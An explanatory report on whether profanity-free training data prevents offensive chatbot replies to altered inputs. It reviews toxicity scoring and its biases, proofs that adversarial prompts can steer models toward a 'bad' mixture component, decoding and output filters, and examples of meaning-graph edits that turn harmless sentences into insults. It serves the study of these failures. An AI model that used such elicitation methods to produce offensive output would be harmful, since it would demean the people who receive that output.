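# Offensive chatbot replies from altered inputs, and how far keeping profanity out of training data prevents them

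## The question and the terms it uses

A dialogue model, or chatbot, is a program that reads a conversation and writes the next turn. It learns from very large amounts of human text, some of it insulting or hateful, and can learn to produce similar text. Offensive output is model text that insults, demeans, threatens or expresses hate, with or without swear words. A model's reply also depends on its input, so a deliberate change to that input may cause offensive output. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it can be anything from a misspelling to a change of meaning. Researchers who build datasets by altering conversations sometimes argue that the risk is small because the people who wrote the original conversations had instructions not to swear.

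Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) make this argument briefly in the ethics statement of *DEAM*, which presents a method for scoring how coherent a conversation is. They created incoherent conversations to train the scorer using semantic edits, which means they changed a representation of each conversation's meaning and had a program turn the result back into text. Their main concern is that this could produce offensive conversations. They argue that two source datasets, TopicalChat and PersonaChat, reduce that chance because the collectors asked the crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) to talk "without profanity and inappropriate utterances". They concede that the possibility "is not zero" and that attacks could bring out abusive content, and they leave the problem to security research. Their experiments measure how closely the coherence scores track human ratings, not how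 often the edited text is offensive, so the safety claim rests on plausible reasoning without a measurement to support it.

### Possible, findable, frequent

The statement runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One is a claim about possibility, that some input gives the model some chance of writing something offensive. This claim is very weak, so accepting it by saying "not zero" concedes almost nothing.

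Another question is whether an adversary, meaning a person who wants an offensive reply, can find a trigger by searching. A trigger is an input, or part of one, that makes the model give the chosen kind of reply. The answer depends on what the adversary may change, how many tries they get and whether they can see inside the model. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the reply the adversary wanted.

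The remaining claim is about how often chatbots give offensive replies in ordinary use, which depends on what users type. It also needs a denominator, since a rate per reply differs from a rate per conversation.

A model that rarely offends in everyday use can still have inputs that provoke it, which an adversary could search for. It might offend once in a hundred thousand everyday replies and almost every time on one odd string that no everyday user would type. Keeping profanity out of the training data most directly affects how often the model offends in everyday use. It is much less clear that this affects what an adversary can find, because an adversary looks for exactly the inputs that ordinary data does not contain.

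In *SAFETYKIT*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) show that a chatbot's rate of offensive replies can vary widely with the input. They sent five systems 180 messages of each of four kinds and ran three detection tools on the replies. For the larger version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, at least one tool flagged 2.8% of the replies to bland messages, 15% of the replies to tweets, 23% of the replies to people trying to goad a chatbot, and 28% of the replies to offensive messages. For DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit, the share was 9% for bland messages and 44% for offensive ones. The samples are small (2.8% is five replies), the tools make mistakes, and the systems are primitive by present standards, so the percentages do not carry over to current chatbots. But the differences are large enough that a rate of offensive output for either model has to be reported with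 the kind of message that produced it.

### Where the offence appears

A semantic edit can lead to offence in two ways. First, the edited text may itself be offensive, as when changing one concept in a compliment about somebody's cooking turns it into an insult. No chatbot has to be involved, but the insult stays in a dataset, where a later model may learn from it. Second, the edited text may be harmless but make a chatbot reply offensively.

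The DEAM statement is mainly about offensive edited text. The edited dialogues go to a classifier that scores their coherence and doesn't write replies. Clean source dialogues plausibly help keep the edited text clean, since the edits mostly recombine material from them, but a pretrained model writes the final sentences and can use words that the sources don't contain. A chatbot's reply draws on everything the chatbot learned in training, wherever the prompt came from, so evidence that the edited dialogues are clean doesn't show whether the replies to them would be.

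A chatbot can also agree with something offensive that the user says. Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect, and distinguish it from the instigator effect, in which the system produces the harmful content itself. A reply such as "Yes, exactly" is offensive only because of the message it answers. Models could have learned this from people. *Just Say No* (2021), a study of 2,000 Reddit threads, found that 42% of human replies to toxic comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. It also found that DialoGPT was twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

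How often a chatbot agrees with an offensive input is hard to measure. Dinan and colleagues wrote 510 inputs that attach a negative adjective to a social group, and used four automatic methods to classify whether each reply agreed. The share of DialoGPT's replies counted as affirming was 76% by positive sentiment, 72% by a classifier that reads the reply in context, 22% by a classifier trained to detect agreement, and 4% by the absence of any negation. More than half of the replies opened with a phrase common on Reddit about why the user was "being downvoted", which contains a negation but expresses sympathy. When three of the researchers labelled 75 replies by hand, the classifier that reads context matched their labels best, with a correlation of 0.61, while checking for negation did no better than chance.

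### Training, and where curation can act

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text, usually from the web. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which teaches the model, for example, to hold a conversation or decline certain requests. Developers of current chatbots add further rounds in which people or other models rate the replies.

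BlenderBot shows the difference in scale. According to *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), the model was pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit and then fine-tuned on a handful of crowdsourced datasets, including a version of PersonaChat, which DEAM also uses. Unlike the Reddit users, the crowd workers were instructed not to offend.

Dataset curation means controlling what enters the training data. One of several methods is to tell writers what to leave out. This works only for commissioned text, which in practice means fine-tuning data. Writers are told before they write, so nothing has to be detected afterwards, but the method depends on whether they comply and how they interpret the instruction.

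The easiest way to filter existing text is with a blocklist, a list of words whose presence causes a text to be removed. A blocklist is fast and anyone can inspect it, but it ignores context, and the results depend on who wrote it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a different word list to search C4, a large web corpus that had been filtered with a blocklist. It found about 158,000 possibly offensive terms for minority groups, but only 47 possibly offensive words of other kinds. Blocklists can also remove too much. Dinan and colleagues point out that a widely used one includes a slang word used among gay men, so filtering with it can remove LGBTQ+ people's own conversations.

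A classifier, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, can judge whole sentences. Xu and colleagues used one to filter training data in two ways. The first method removed a reply if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it. This can catch a "yes, exactly" after a hateful remark, which a check on the reply alone would miss. The second method removed everything a person had written if the classifier flagged more than 12% of their posts. This removes a habitual abuser's subtler messages, including ones the classifier would miss individually, but it also removes that person's harmless posts.

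Xu and colleagues argue that pretraining data must be filtered too, because fine-tuning sets are often already clean and a model can retain and produce offensive language from its pretraining data. If they are right, this limits how far a ban on swearing in PersonaChat can prevent offensive replies from any chatbot fine-tuned on it. Pretraining matters less for DEAM's edited text, whose wording comes largely from the dialogues themselves.

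Developers can also check replies as the model writes them and replace offensive ones with a stock answer or a change of subject. This filter is part of the finished system and does not change the training data. It may make a chatbot look well behaved even if the underlying model still produces offensive replies, so it matters whether an experimenter tested the model alone or with the filter.

### Profanity and offence

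Profanity means swear words and vulgar terms. It overlaps with offence only in part, and all four combinations are easy to produce:

| | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Profane** | "You're a damn fool." | "Damn, that soup is good." |
| **Not profane** | "Nobody would notice if you stopped coming." | "That soup is good." |

*HateCheck* (2020), a suite of 29 tests for hate speech detectors, makes this distinction. It contrasts hateful sentences with harmless ones that differ from them as little as possible, and it tests slurs separately from ordinary swearing. According to *Checking HateCheck* (2022), 140 of the sentences in *HateCheck* use profanity to express hate and 100 use it harmlessly.

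Dinan and colleagues tested a standard list of bad words on 500 labelled utterances from conversations between people and chatbots. Of the utterances the list flagged, 94% were unsafe, but it found only 7% of all the unsafe utterances. People in these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot, so veiled insults are probably more common there than elsewhere, and the list might do better on ordinary text. Even if it did much better, a dataset could pass a profanity check and still contain a good deal of contempt. The instruction that Ghazarian and colleagues cite goes further, since it also asked workers to avoid "inappropriate utterances". Their argument depends mostly on that part of the instruction, which no word list can verify.

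### Toxicity scores

Counting offensive replies among thousands requires automatic scoring. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or hateful. For most of the past decade, the usual source of these scores was Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It is still running as of October 2026, but its last day will be 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

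To produce the scores, people mark which comments are toxic, and a model learns to predict their marks. The service then applies that model to new text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service has separate scores for profanity, insult, threat and identity attack, so in principle it distinguishes swearing from toxicity.

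Readers often disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real body of text. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that four in five readers would object. Researchers choose their own cut-off, often 0.5 or 0.7, above which they count a text as toxic. The service also scores each text on its own, so a chatbot's reply of agreement gets the same score whatever it agrees with.

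Perspective has also changed over time, without notice to its users. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings on which researchers test how language models continue a text. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored the same openings with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A fall in reported toxicity between two papers written years apart may therefore be partly, or even wholly, due to changes in Perspective.

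Some of the errors follow a pattern tied to dialect. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared sentences of similar meaning with and without African American English expressions. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.04 and gave a dialect spelling of the same words 0.24. Across four collections of tweets, video captions and interviews, texts with more of these expressions generally scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for grammar and topic, though the effect was weaker in the interviews. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trace the problem to labels from human annotators who were insensitive to differences in dialect.

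Identity terms also raise toxicity scores. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a score of 32% for a sentence in which "a Black woman" agrees with a previous comment, and 3% for the same sentence with "a French man". This is probably because such terms appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments used to train the classifiers.

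Perspective does worst on harmless swearing. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) included 18 benign sentences with swear words in its benchmark, and Perspective rated all 18 toxic. The paper also cites an earlier test in which adding one swear word to a three-word compliment raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82. Perspective underrates polite hostility, and the paper's examples of sexual harassment averaged 22% on Perspective and 80% in human ratings. Piedras and colleagues wrote the sentences to expose weaknesses, and the human ratings are their own, so these results show the direction of Perspective's errors but not its error rate on ordinary text.

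Perspective detected 35% of the unsafe utterances among the 500 that Dinan and colleagues used for their word list, and a classifier trained on dialogue detected 49%. Newer tools such as Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text according to a written policy, let the user define harm. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that has both fixed versions and a statement of the limits of what it measures.

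They are most worried about studies that use the same tool to filter training data and to grade the model's output. Suppose researchers remove everything that Perspective flags from a training corpus, train a model on the rest, and then use Perspective to grade what the model writes. Perspective misses polite contempt in the corpus, the model learns it, and Perspective misses it again in the output, so the model appears less offensive than human readers would find it.

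## What probability theory says about excluding offensive replies

Ghazarian and colleagues' "not zero" doesn't by itself show that some input can make an offensive reply likely. A language model gives every string of text some probability, and inputs shift those probabilities, but the conclusion also requires an assumption about how far inputs can shift them. The theorems in this area differ mainly in which assumption they make.

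### From possible to likely

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A power of e is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. So does every string, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This holds for a model trained only on polite text, and even for one with random parameters.

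A positive probability can still be extremely small. If an insult has ten tokens and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole insult has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A system that wrote a billion replies a second would take, on average, more than two thousand times the age of the universe to produce it once. The chance of producing any insult at all may be far larger, because there are so many possible insults, but softmax alone gives no way to estimate that chance.

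Inputs do shift these probabilities. For example, BlenderBot's share of flagged replies was ten times as high for offensive messages as for bland ones. But suppose a model's chance of replying with an insult ranges from one in a billion to one in a million, depending on the input. Both premises hold for this model, yet no input makes it likely to insult anyone.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers, the design behind most current language models, can produce any output. In simplified form, each layer of a transformer takes a list of numbers x and returns x plus a correction. The layer rescales x to a standard size before computing the correction, so the correction stays below a fixed limit however large x is. To get a chosen output y, one needs an x that equals y minus the correction computed from x. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classical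 result in topology, guarantees that such an x exists. The proof assumes almost nothing about training, so it applies however clean the training data was.

But the adversary must control the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. Someone typing a message can produce only the embeddings of actual tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through typed prompts. They also point out that a function that returns its input unchanged can produce every output, and that an input may exist even if no one can find it efficiently. They made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that could not have been in its training data. An insult obtained this way would therefore not show whether the model had learned from insults.

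### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, deal with prompts made of ordinary text, and they need a different assumption. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. One can think of the parts as the styles of different sources in the training data, such as courteous forums and abusive ones. If the bad part has weight $a$ before any input, the probability of a text is

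$$P = a\,P_- + (1-a)\,P_+$$

where $P_-$ is its probability under the bad part and $P_+$ its probability under the good part.

An input changes the weights. Text that the bad part would be much likelier to write shifts the model towards the bad part, by Bayes' rule. After an input $s$, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measure the average score of what the model writes next. Their main theorem has three conditions. First, the bad part must have some weight, however small. Second, its average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible input. Third, the two parts must remain distinguishable. In text generated by the bad part, each new sentence must on average be more than $e^\beta$ times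 as likely under the bad part as under the good one (strictly, the average logarithm of this ratio must exceed $\beta$), however long the text already is.

Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, for any margin $\epsilon$ one chooses, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{a}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

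To prove this, Wolf and colleagues draw sentences from the bad part. After $n$ sentences, the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ exceeds $n\beta$ on average, so it must exceed $n\beta$ for at least one sequence. With enough sentences, the ratio outweighs any starting odds against the bad part, and the model behaves almost exactly like that part. The proof gives an upper bound on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may also work.

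The bad part's weight enters the formula only through its logarithm, so each halving of the weight adds the same fixed amount to the length.

The prompts in the proof consist of text that the bad part would generate, which for offence means a run of hostile sentences, not a clean conversation with a few words changed. Most sentences in an edited TopicalChat dialogue are presumably ones that a well-behaved writer could produce, so they would leave the odds of the bad part roughly unchanged or lower them. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect offensive replies to semantic edits of polite dialogue.

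### A worked mixture

Suppose that each hostile sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by $r = 2$. If the bad part starts with a weight of 1%, its odds are 1 to 99, and it takes about 6.6 doublings to make them even. Now suppose that filtering the training data cuts the weight to 0.01%:

| Weight of the bad part | Starting odds | Hostile sentences needed for even odds | Weight after 10 hostile sentences |
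|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 13.3 | 9% |

After the hundredfold cut, the adversary needs about 6.7 more sentences. For someone whose messages leave the odds unchanged, the same cut makes replies from the bad part a hundred times rarer. If real models behaved like this, filtering would help ordinary users a great deal but do much less to stop a patient adversary.

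The numbers in this model are invented, not measured from any chatbot. The model also assumes that removing 99% of hostile text cuts the bad part's weight by 99%, and that filtering does not change $r$. The result is sensitive to $r$. If each sentence multiplied the odds by only 1.1, offsetting the hundredfold cut would take about 48 more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues' estimates imply much larger values of $r$. They experimented with Llama models, including Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta chatbot from 2023. Since nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, they fine-tuned copies to express an undesirable attitude and used these as stand-ins. Their estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 20, so each sentence would multiply the odds by between about 150 and 500 million. They estimated starting weights between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. Less than one extra sentence would offset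 a hundredfold cut in the starting weight.

The training that makes a chatbot polite may also increase $r$. The estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for a model with only pretraining. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Whether real models are mixtures

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, one scoring better than the other, so it is trivially true that a model is a mixture. The theorem's other conditions determine which models it covers. One is that the bad part stays bad after every input. This is a strong requirement, because people who write abuse in one thread may write kindly in another, and a model of their text would do the same. The theorem doesn't apply to a model with no such part. The condition that the two parts be distinguishable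 is less demanding than it looks. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds, with a different formula for the length, when the gap between the parts shrinks slowly as the text gets longer.

Their experiments partly support the mixture view. When they fed the chat model text from a badly behaved copy, formatted as turns of a chat, its replies turned bad after roughly three sentences, about as many as their fitted values implied. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. When plain line breaks separated the sentences instead, the chat model resisted well enough that the researchers used it as their example of the good part of the mixture. The number of hostile sentences alone would not predict that difference. The behaviours they report, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, also overlap only partly with offensive output.

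Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a similar account more directly. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They derived a formula in which a model starts with a prior weight on each task and updates it by Bayes' rule with every example. They fitted this formula to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with only pretraining and one that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The further training lowered the prior weight on unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back, as the mixture theorem predicts.

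The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Three formulas that don't use Bayes' rule fitted the real models about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, against 0.163 for the Bayesian formula. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but Arora and colleagues tested this on small models that they had trained on artificial data. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. On the artificial data, a small amount of fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, while larger amounts also changed what the model knew about the unwanted task. The amount of training a developer uses to suppress a behaviour may therefore matter.

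*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) also reaches a similar conclusion, without a two-part mixture. It divides a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is how it is worded. The paper proves that an adversary who may change only the query can succeed even after safety training, provided that the training leaves harmful replies possible. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, which the paper supports by citing experiments. The result covers only changes of wording, so it does not apply to a semantic edit that turns praise into an insult, because such an edit changes the concept.

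Su and colleagues have a separate theorem about pretraining that bears on dataset curation. It limits how far a model's replies to harmful prompts can depart from the replies it learned to imitate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is the sum of the model's average training error and an allowance for new data, divided by the share of training prompts that have a harmful concept. If that sum is 0.005 and 1% of the prompts are harmful, the limit is 0.5, so the model must imitate harmful replies to some degree. If filtering cuts the share to 0.01%, the limit rises to 50, which has no effect because the scale ends at 1. Filtering can therefore remove the proof that a model will imitate harmful text, but it doesn't prove that the model won't.

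### Decoding rules, length limits and output checks

The argument so far concerns the probabilities a model computes, but a deployed chatbot also uses a decoding rule to choose tokens from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%, and drops the rest. Under either rule, many strings have a probability of exactly zero, so the premise that every string is possible is false for the finished system. Either rule will usually exclude a swear word that has a probability of one in a thousand after a bland message.

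Decoding rules are a good answer to the bare claim that the chance is "not zero", but a much weaker one to Wolf and colleagues. They note that their prompts also work under greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because the whole model converges on its bad part and offensive words become the likely ones. Decoding rules also apply to one token at a time, so they do little against an insult made of ordinary words. And they protect only while the operator controls the settings. Su and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the decoding settings alone drew harmful replies from models with safety training.

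Limits on input length fit the theorem better. In the worked mixture, with a cap of ten sentences, the bad part can reach a weight of 91% if it started at 1%, but only 9% if it started at 0.01%, so filtering and a cap are more useful together than apart. Wolf and colleagues agree that limiting prompt length may in theory serve as a guardrail. But their formula gives only an upper bound on the length an adversary needs, so a shorter prompt may succeed. An adversary can also spread hostile text over several turns. The chatbot's polite replies then add weight to the good part, so the adversary needs more text in total, but Wolf and colleagues prove that the attack still works under somewhat stronger conditions.

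An output check can in principle exclude offensive replies whatever probabilities the model assigns them. Wolf and colleagues analyse one version, in which the system writes $n$ replies and sends the best-behaved one. An attacker then needs $\log n/\beta$ more sentences in the prompt, or four more for 16 replies in the worked mixture. The attack still succeeds because all the replies can be bad at once. Their proof doesn't cover a system that can reject every reply and send a stock answer instead. The protection in that case depends on how reliably the check recognises offence.

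Theoretical results point both ways on whether offensive replies can be excluded. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that no efficient prompt filter can work for some language models, because an adversary can easily construct harmful prompts that such a filter cannot tell from harmless ones. They also identify a setting in which filtering the output is computationally intractable. These results show that no efficient filtering method works for every model, but they don't establish how well a filter works on a particular chatbot.

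Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a more encouraging result for systems with a narrow purpose, such as customer support. Their method gives an upper bound on the probability that a system strays outside its subject, even for adversarial inputs. They report tight bounds on several datasets with little increase in refusals. Such a bound is much more useful to an operator than knowing that the probability is above zero, but it doesn't cover offensive replies that stay on the subject, such as an insult to a customer in a reply about their broadband.

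### Rates and the cost of searching

None of these theorems gives a rate of offensive replies. Calculating one from the mixture model would require knowing the weight of the bad part in a particular chatbot, how much each sentence changes the odds, and what users actually type. Wolf and colleagues could estimate the first two only through proxies.

The theorems also don't cover how hard it is to find a suitable input. If an offensive reply to a fixed message has probability p, repeating the message takes 1/p attempts on average to produce one, so a reply with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 attempts. A better input could reduce this to a handful, but somebody has to find it first. The mixture proof uses text drawn from the bad part, which a real adversary can't access. Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of the model instead, which requires either a model with public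 parameters or a similar one to stand in for it. How many attempts an adversary needs without such a copy, and how often they succeed, depend on the chatbot and the search method, and researchers have to measure both.

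## Edits to clean dialogue that were not designed to offend

Researchers alter conversations for many reasons unrelated to offence, such as testing whether a chatbot can handle misspellings. If small changes often turned clean dialogue into abuse, some of this work should show it, even though nobody was looking for a trigger. We begin with DEAM, the coherence scorer, because its semantic edits change what the speakers say.

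### Editing a graph of the meaning

DEAM's edits use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. The nodes are concepts, such as a person or an action, and the edges are relations between them, such as who performs the action. AMR leaves out most grammar, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" have the same graph. It also marks negation explicitly. An editor can therefore change a sentence's meaning by replacing one node or adding one negation mark, without repairing the sentence by hand.

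Ghazarian and colleagues' pipeline has four steps. First, a version of T5, a Google model that converts one text into another, translates a conversation into AMR graphs. A program then edits the graphs. A second version of T5 turns them back into sentences and adjusts the grammar. For example, when an edit replaced "watch" with "listen" in a question about *Sesame Street*, the model added "to". Finally, a classifier learns to tell the original conversations from the edited ones, and the probability it gives to "coherent" is the score.

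The edits imitate four faults common in the chatbots of the time:

- **Contradiction:** copy part of the graph to another place in the conversation and reverse its meaning, by adding a negation or substituting an antonym.
- **Wrong reference:** replace a pronoun with another pronoun or a noun from the same conversation.
- **Irrelevancy:** replace a concept with a random one from another utterance in the same conversation.
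- **Reduced engagement:** delete a question, the most detailed utterance, or some of the details in an utterance.

The published description of these steps includes no check on whether the new sentence is rude.

### How harmless sentences can combine into an insult

Suppose a conversation contains "My sister arrived today" and "That dog is filthy". With the labels simplified, the two graphs are:

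```
arrive                     filthy
  who:  my sister            what: that dog
  when: today
```

The irrelevancy edit might replace the dog in the second graph with the sister from the first:

```
filthy
  what: my sister
```

If "my sister" and "that dog" were swapped in "My sister arrived today" and "That dog is filthy", the text generator would write "My sister is filthy". Both original sentences were harmless, and the insult contains no profanity, so a ban on swearing would not have prevented it and a blocklist would not catch it. The other new sentence, "That dog arrived today", offends nobody. Such a swap offends only if it applies a description to a person who would be insulted by it. Polite conversations contain many descriptions that could have this effect, such as "disgusting" for food or "stupid" for films.

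The wrong-reference edit can turn a remark about something else into an insult to the other speaker. For example, if someone says "It is filthy" about a kitchen floor, replacing "it" with "you" gives "You are filthy".

Negation is just as easy to change. The graph of "Your brother is not stupid" contains the concept "stupid" with a negation mark, and deleting the mark leaves "Your brother is stupid". DEAM's contradiction edit adds negations and antonyms, and Ghazarian and colleagues do not describe removing a negation. But adding one can also make a sentence offensive, as when "Your children are welcome here" becomes "Your children are not welcome here".

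In one published example of the contradiction edit, a speaker in the original conversation likes Oscar the Grouch, a *Sesame Street* puppet, and finds him realistic. In the edited version, the speaker hates Oscar and says he doesn't seem realistic. This is harmless because Oscar is a puppet, but the same edit to a sentence about a neighbour or an ethnic group could make it hateful.

Converting text to AMR and back can change its meaning even when nobody edits the graph. In one of the paper's examples, a remark that people hated a basketball player became one that he himself "really hated". In another, a question about whether a man was "not a huge part of the show" became a statement that he was not.

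Most random swaps probably produce nonsense instead of abuse. One published edited dialogue, for instance, asks whether the other speaker "owes" a dog. But the researchers chose the few examples they published, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### What DEAM measured

Ghazarian and colleagues compared DEAM's scores with human ratings of coherence and found a correlation of 0.47 on a set of 125 conversations and 0.19 on a set of 2,200. When they trained the same classifier on cruder edits, such as shuffling or replacing whole utterances, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.32 on the smaller set and 0.14 to 0.15 on the larger. DEAM's semantic edits therefore made better training examples, partly because the edited text reads naturally, as would an insult produced the same way.

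The paper and its appendix give no count of offensive results, so the safety claim was untested. A test would have taken little work. The training and validation sets contain nearly 20,000 edited conversations, and if readers had checked a random 300 and found none offensive, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% were offensive.

If an edit produces an insult, a chatbot may well reply with one. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) examined a selection of highly toxic outputs and found that they often repeated the kind of toxicity in the prompt, although their severity followed no clear pattern. Because the study selected outputs that were already toxic, it does not show how often an insulting message gets an insulting reply. Most edits would leave the message clean, and the relevant evidence for those comes from experiments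 that alter harmless messages and examine the replies.

### Misspellings, paraphrases and missing words

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*. They used a retrieval chatbot, which picks an existing reply instead of writing a new one, and trained one version on Reddit discussions of films and another on Reddit discussions of politics. For each version, they chose 20 sentences and made 1,000 variants of each by adding, removing or replacing a character, and six more by paraphrasing. They measured how similar the variants were to the original sentences and how similar the replies were to the original replies.

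The replies changed more than the inputs did. In the film version, misspelled sentences had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, while the replies to them had a similarity of 0.67 to the original replies. For paraphrases, the figures were 0.84 and 0.64. Replies in the politics version changed less, with similarities of 0.75 for misspellings and 0.77 for paraphrases. In one example, the chatbot called a film hilarious, but when a letter was missing from the film's title, it said it did not find the film funny.

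None of these numbers measures offence, and an edit can change a reply without making offence more likely. If 2% of a chatbot's possible replies are offensive, and a misspelling makes it pick a different reply at random, some polite replies will become offensive. About as many offensive replies will become polite, so the overall rate stays at 2%. Misspellings would still help an adversary, who could try 50 of them on one message and have a 64% chance of at least one offensive reply. An edit makes offence more likely for ordinary users only if it raises the rate itself.

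Detecting such a rise is harder with current chatbots because they can answer the same message differently each time. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, therefore recommends comparing paired prompts under controlled random settings. Repeating each prompt many times and comparing the rates of offensive replies also works.

Recent studies of small edits often measure task performance rather than tone. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) added typos at varying rates to mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and coding tasks, which test whether the answer is right. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applied 26 types of paraphrase to the prompts of 120 tasks and measured performance. It dropped tasks with content judged unethical, such as detecting toxic tweets, because chat models declined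 so many of them, although a change of tone would have been most interesting in those tasks.

The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) is the most similar recent work to DEAM's concept swap. It replaces every occurrence of one word in a model's unfinished reply with an unrelated word, then lets the model continue. Judges record whether the model comments on the odd word, still answers correctly or becomes incoherent, but not whether it becomes rude.

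Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, measured how often two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, produced toxic text when continuing 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model continued each opening 100 times. Neither model had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Even so, most openings never produced a toxic continuation, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%. The worst opening produced 27 toxic continuations in 100 from Llama but 3 from OLMo, so an input that often leads to toxic text from one model may rarely do so with another.

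They then masked words in the openings with the highest rates, looking for changes that would bring the rate below 5 in 100. Masking a single word was usually enough. For one opening about a political news website, Llama's rate was 9 in 100 with the word "Under" and 0 with it masked, so the presence of an ordinary preposition raised the rate.

Some of these falls may be due to chance. An unchanged opening with a true rate of 6% would score below 5 in more than a quarter of fresh sets of 100 runs, and the search has many chances to find such a fall because it tries every word in turn. The falls to zero are more convincing, because the same opening would score 0 only about once in 500 sets. Goethals and colleagues looked only for words whose removal lowered toxicity in the worst openings, and did not measure how often a random one-word change makes a harmless message worse.

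Their paraphrase test measures negative sentiment, which is much broader than offence. They took story prompts that tended to produce gloomy text and had a chatbot reword some of the sentences. OLMo's average negativity fell from 0.39 to 0.31 when the chatbot reworded random sentences, and to 0.28 when it reworded sentences picked out by the masking search. Paraphrasing by a chatbot may make text milder, because chatbots tend to write in a positive tone.

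### Swapping gender words and dialect

In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) ran the largest direct test of how word swaps affect offensive replies. They built two sets of paired Twitter messages, with 300,000 pairs in each, where the messages in a pair differed only in certain words. One set swapped male and female words, such as "he" and "she", and the other swapped standard English expressions and African American English ones, such as "this" and "dis". They sent both sets to two chatbots trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, one that generated its replies and one that retrieved them, and counted offensive replies with a classifier trained on dialogue.

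| Words exchanged | Chatbot | Offensive replies to male or standard wording | Offensive replies to female or dialect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Writes replies | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Gender | Retrieves replies | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Dialect | Writes replies | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Dialect | Retrieves replies | 12.4% | 16.4% |

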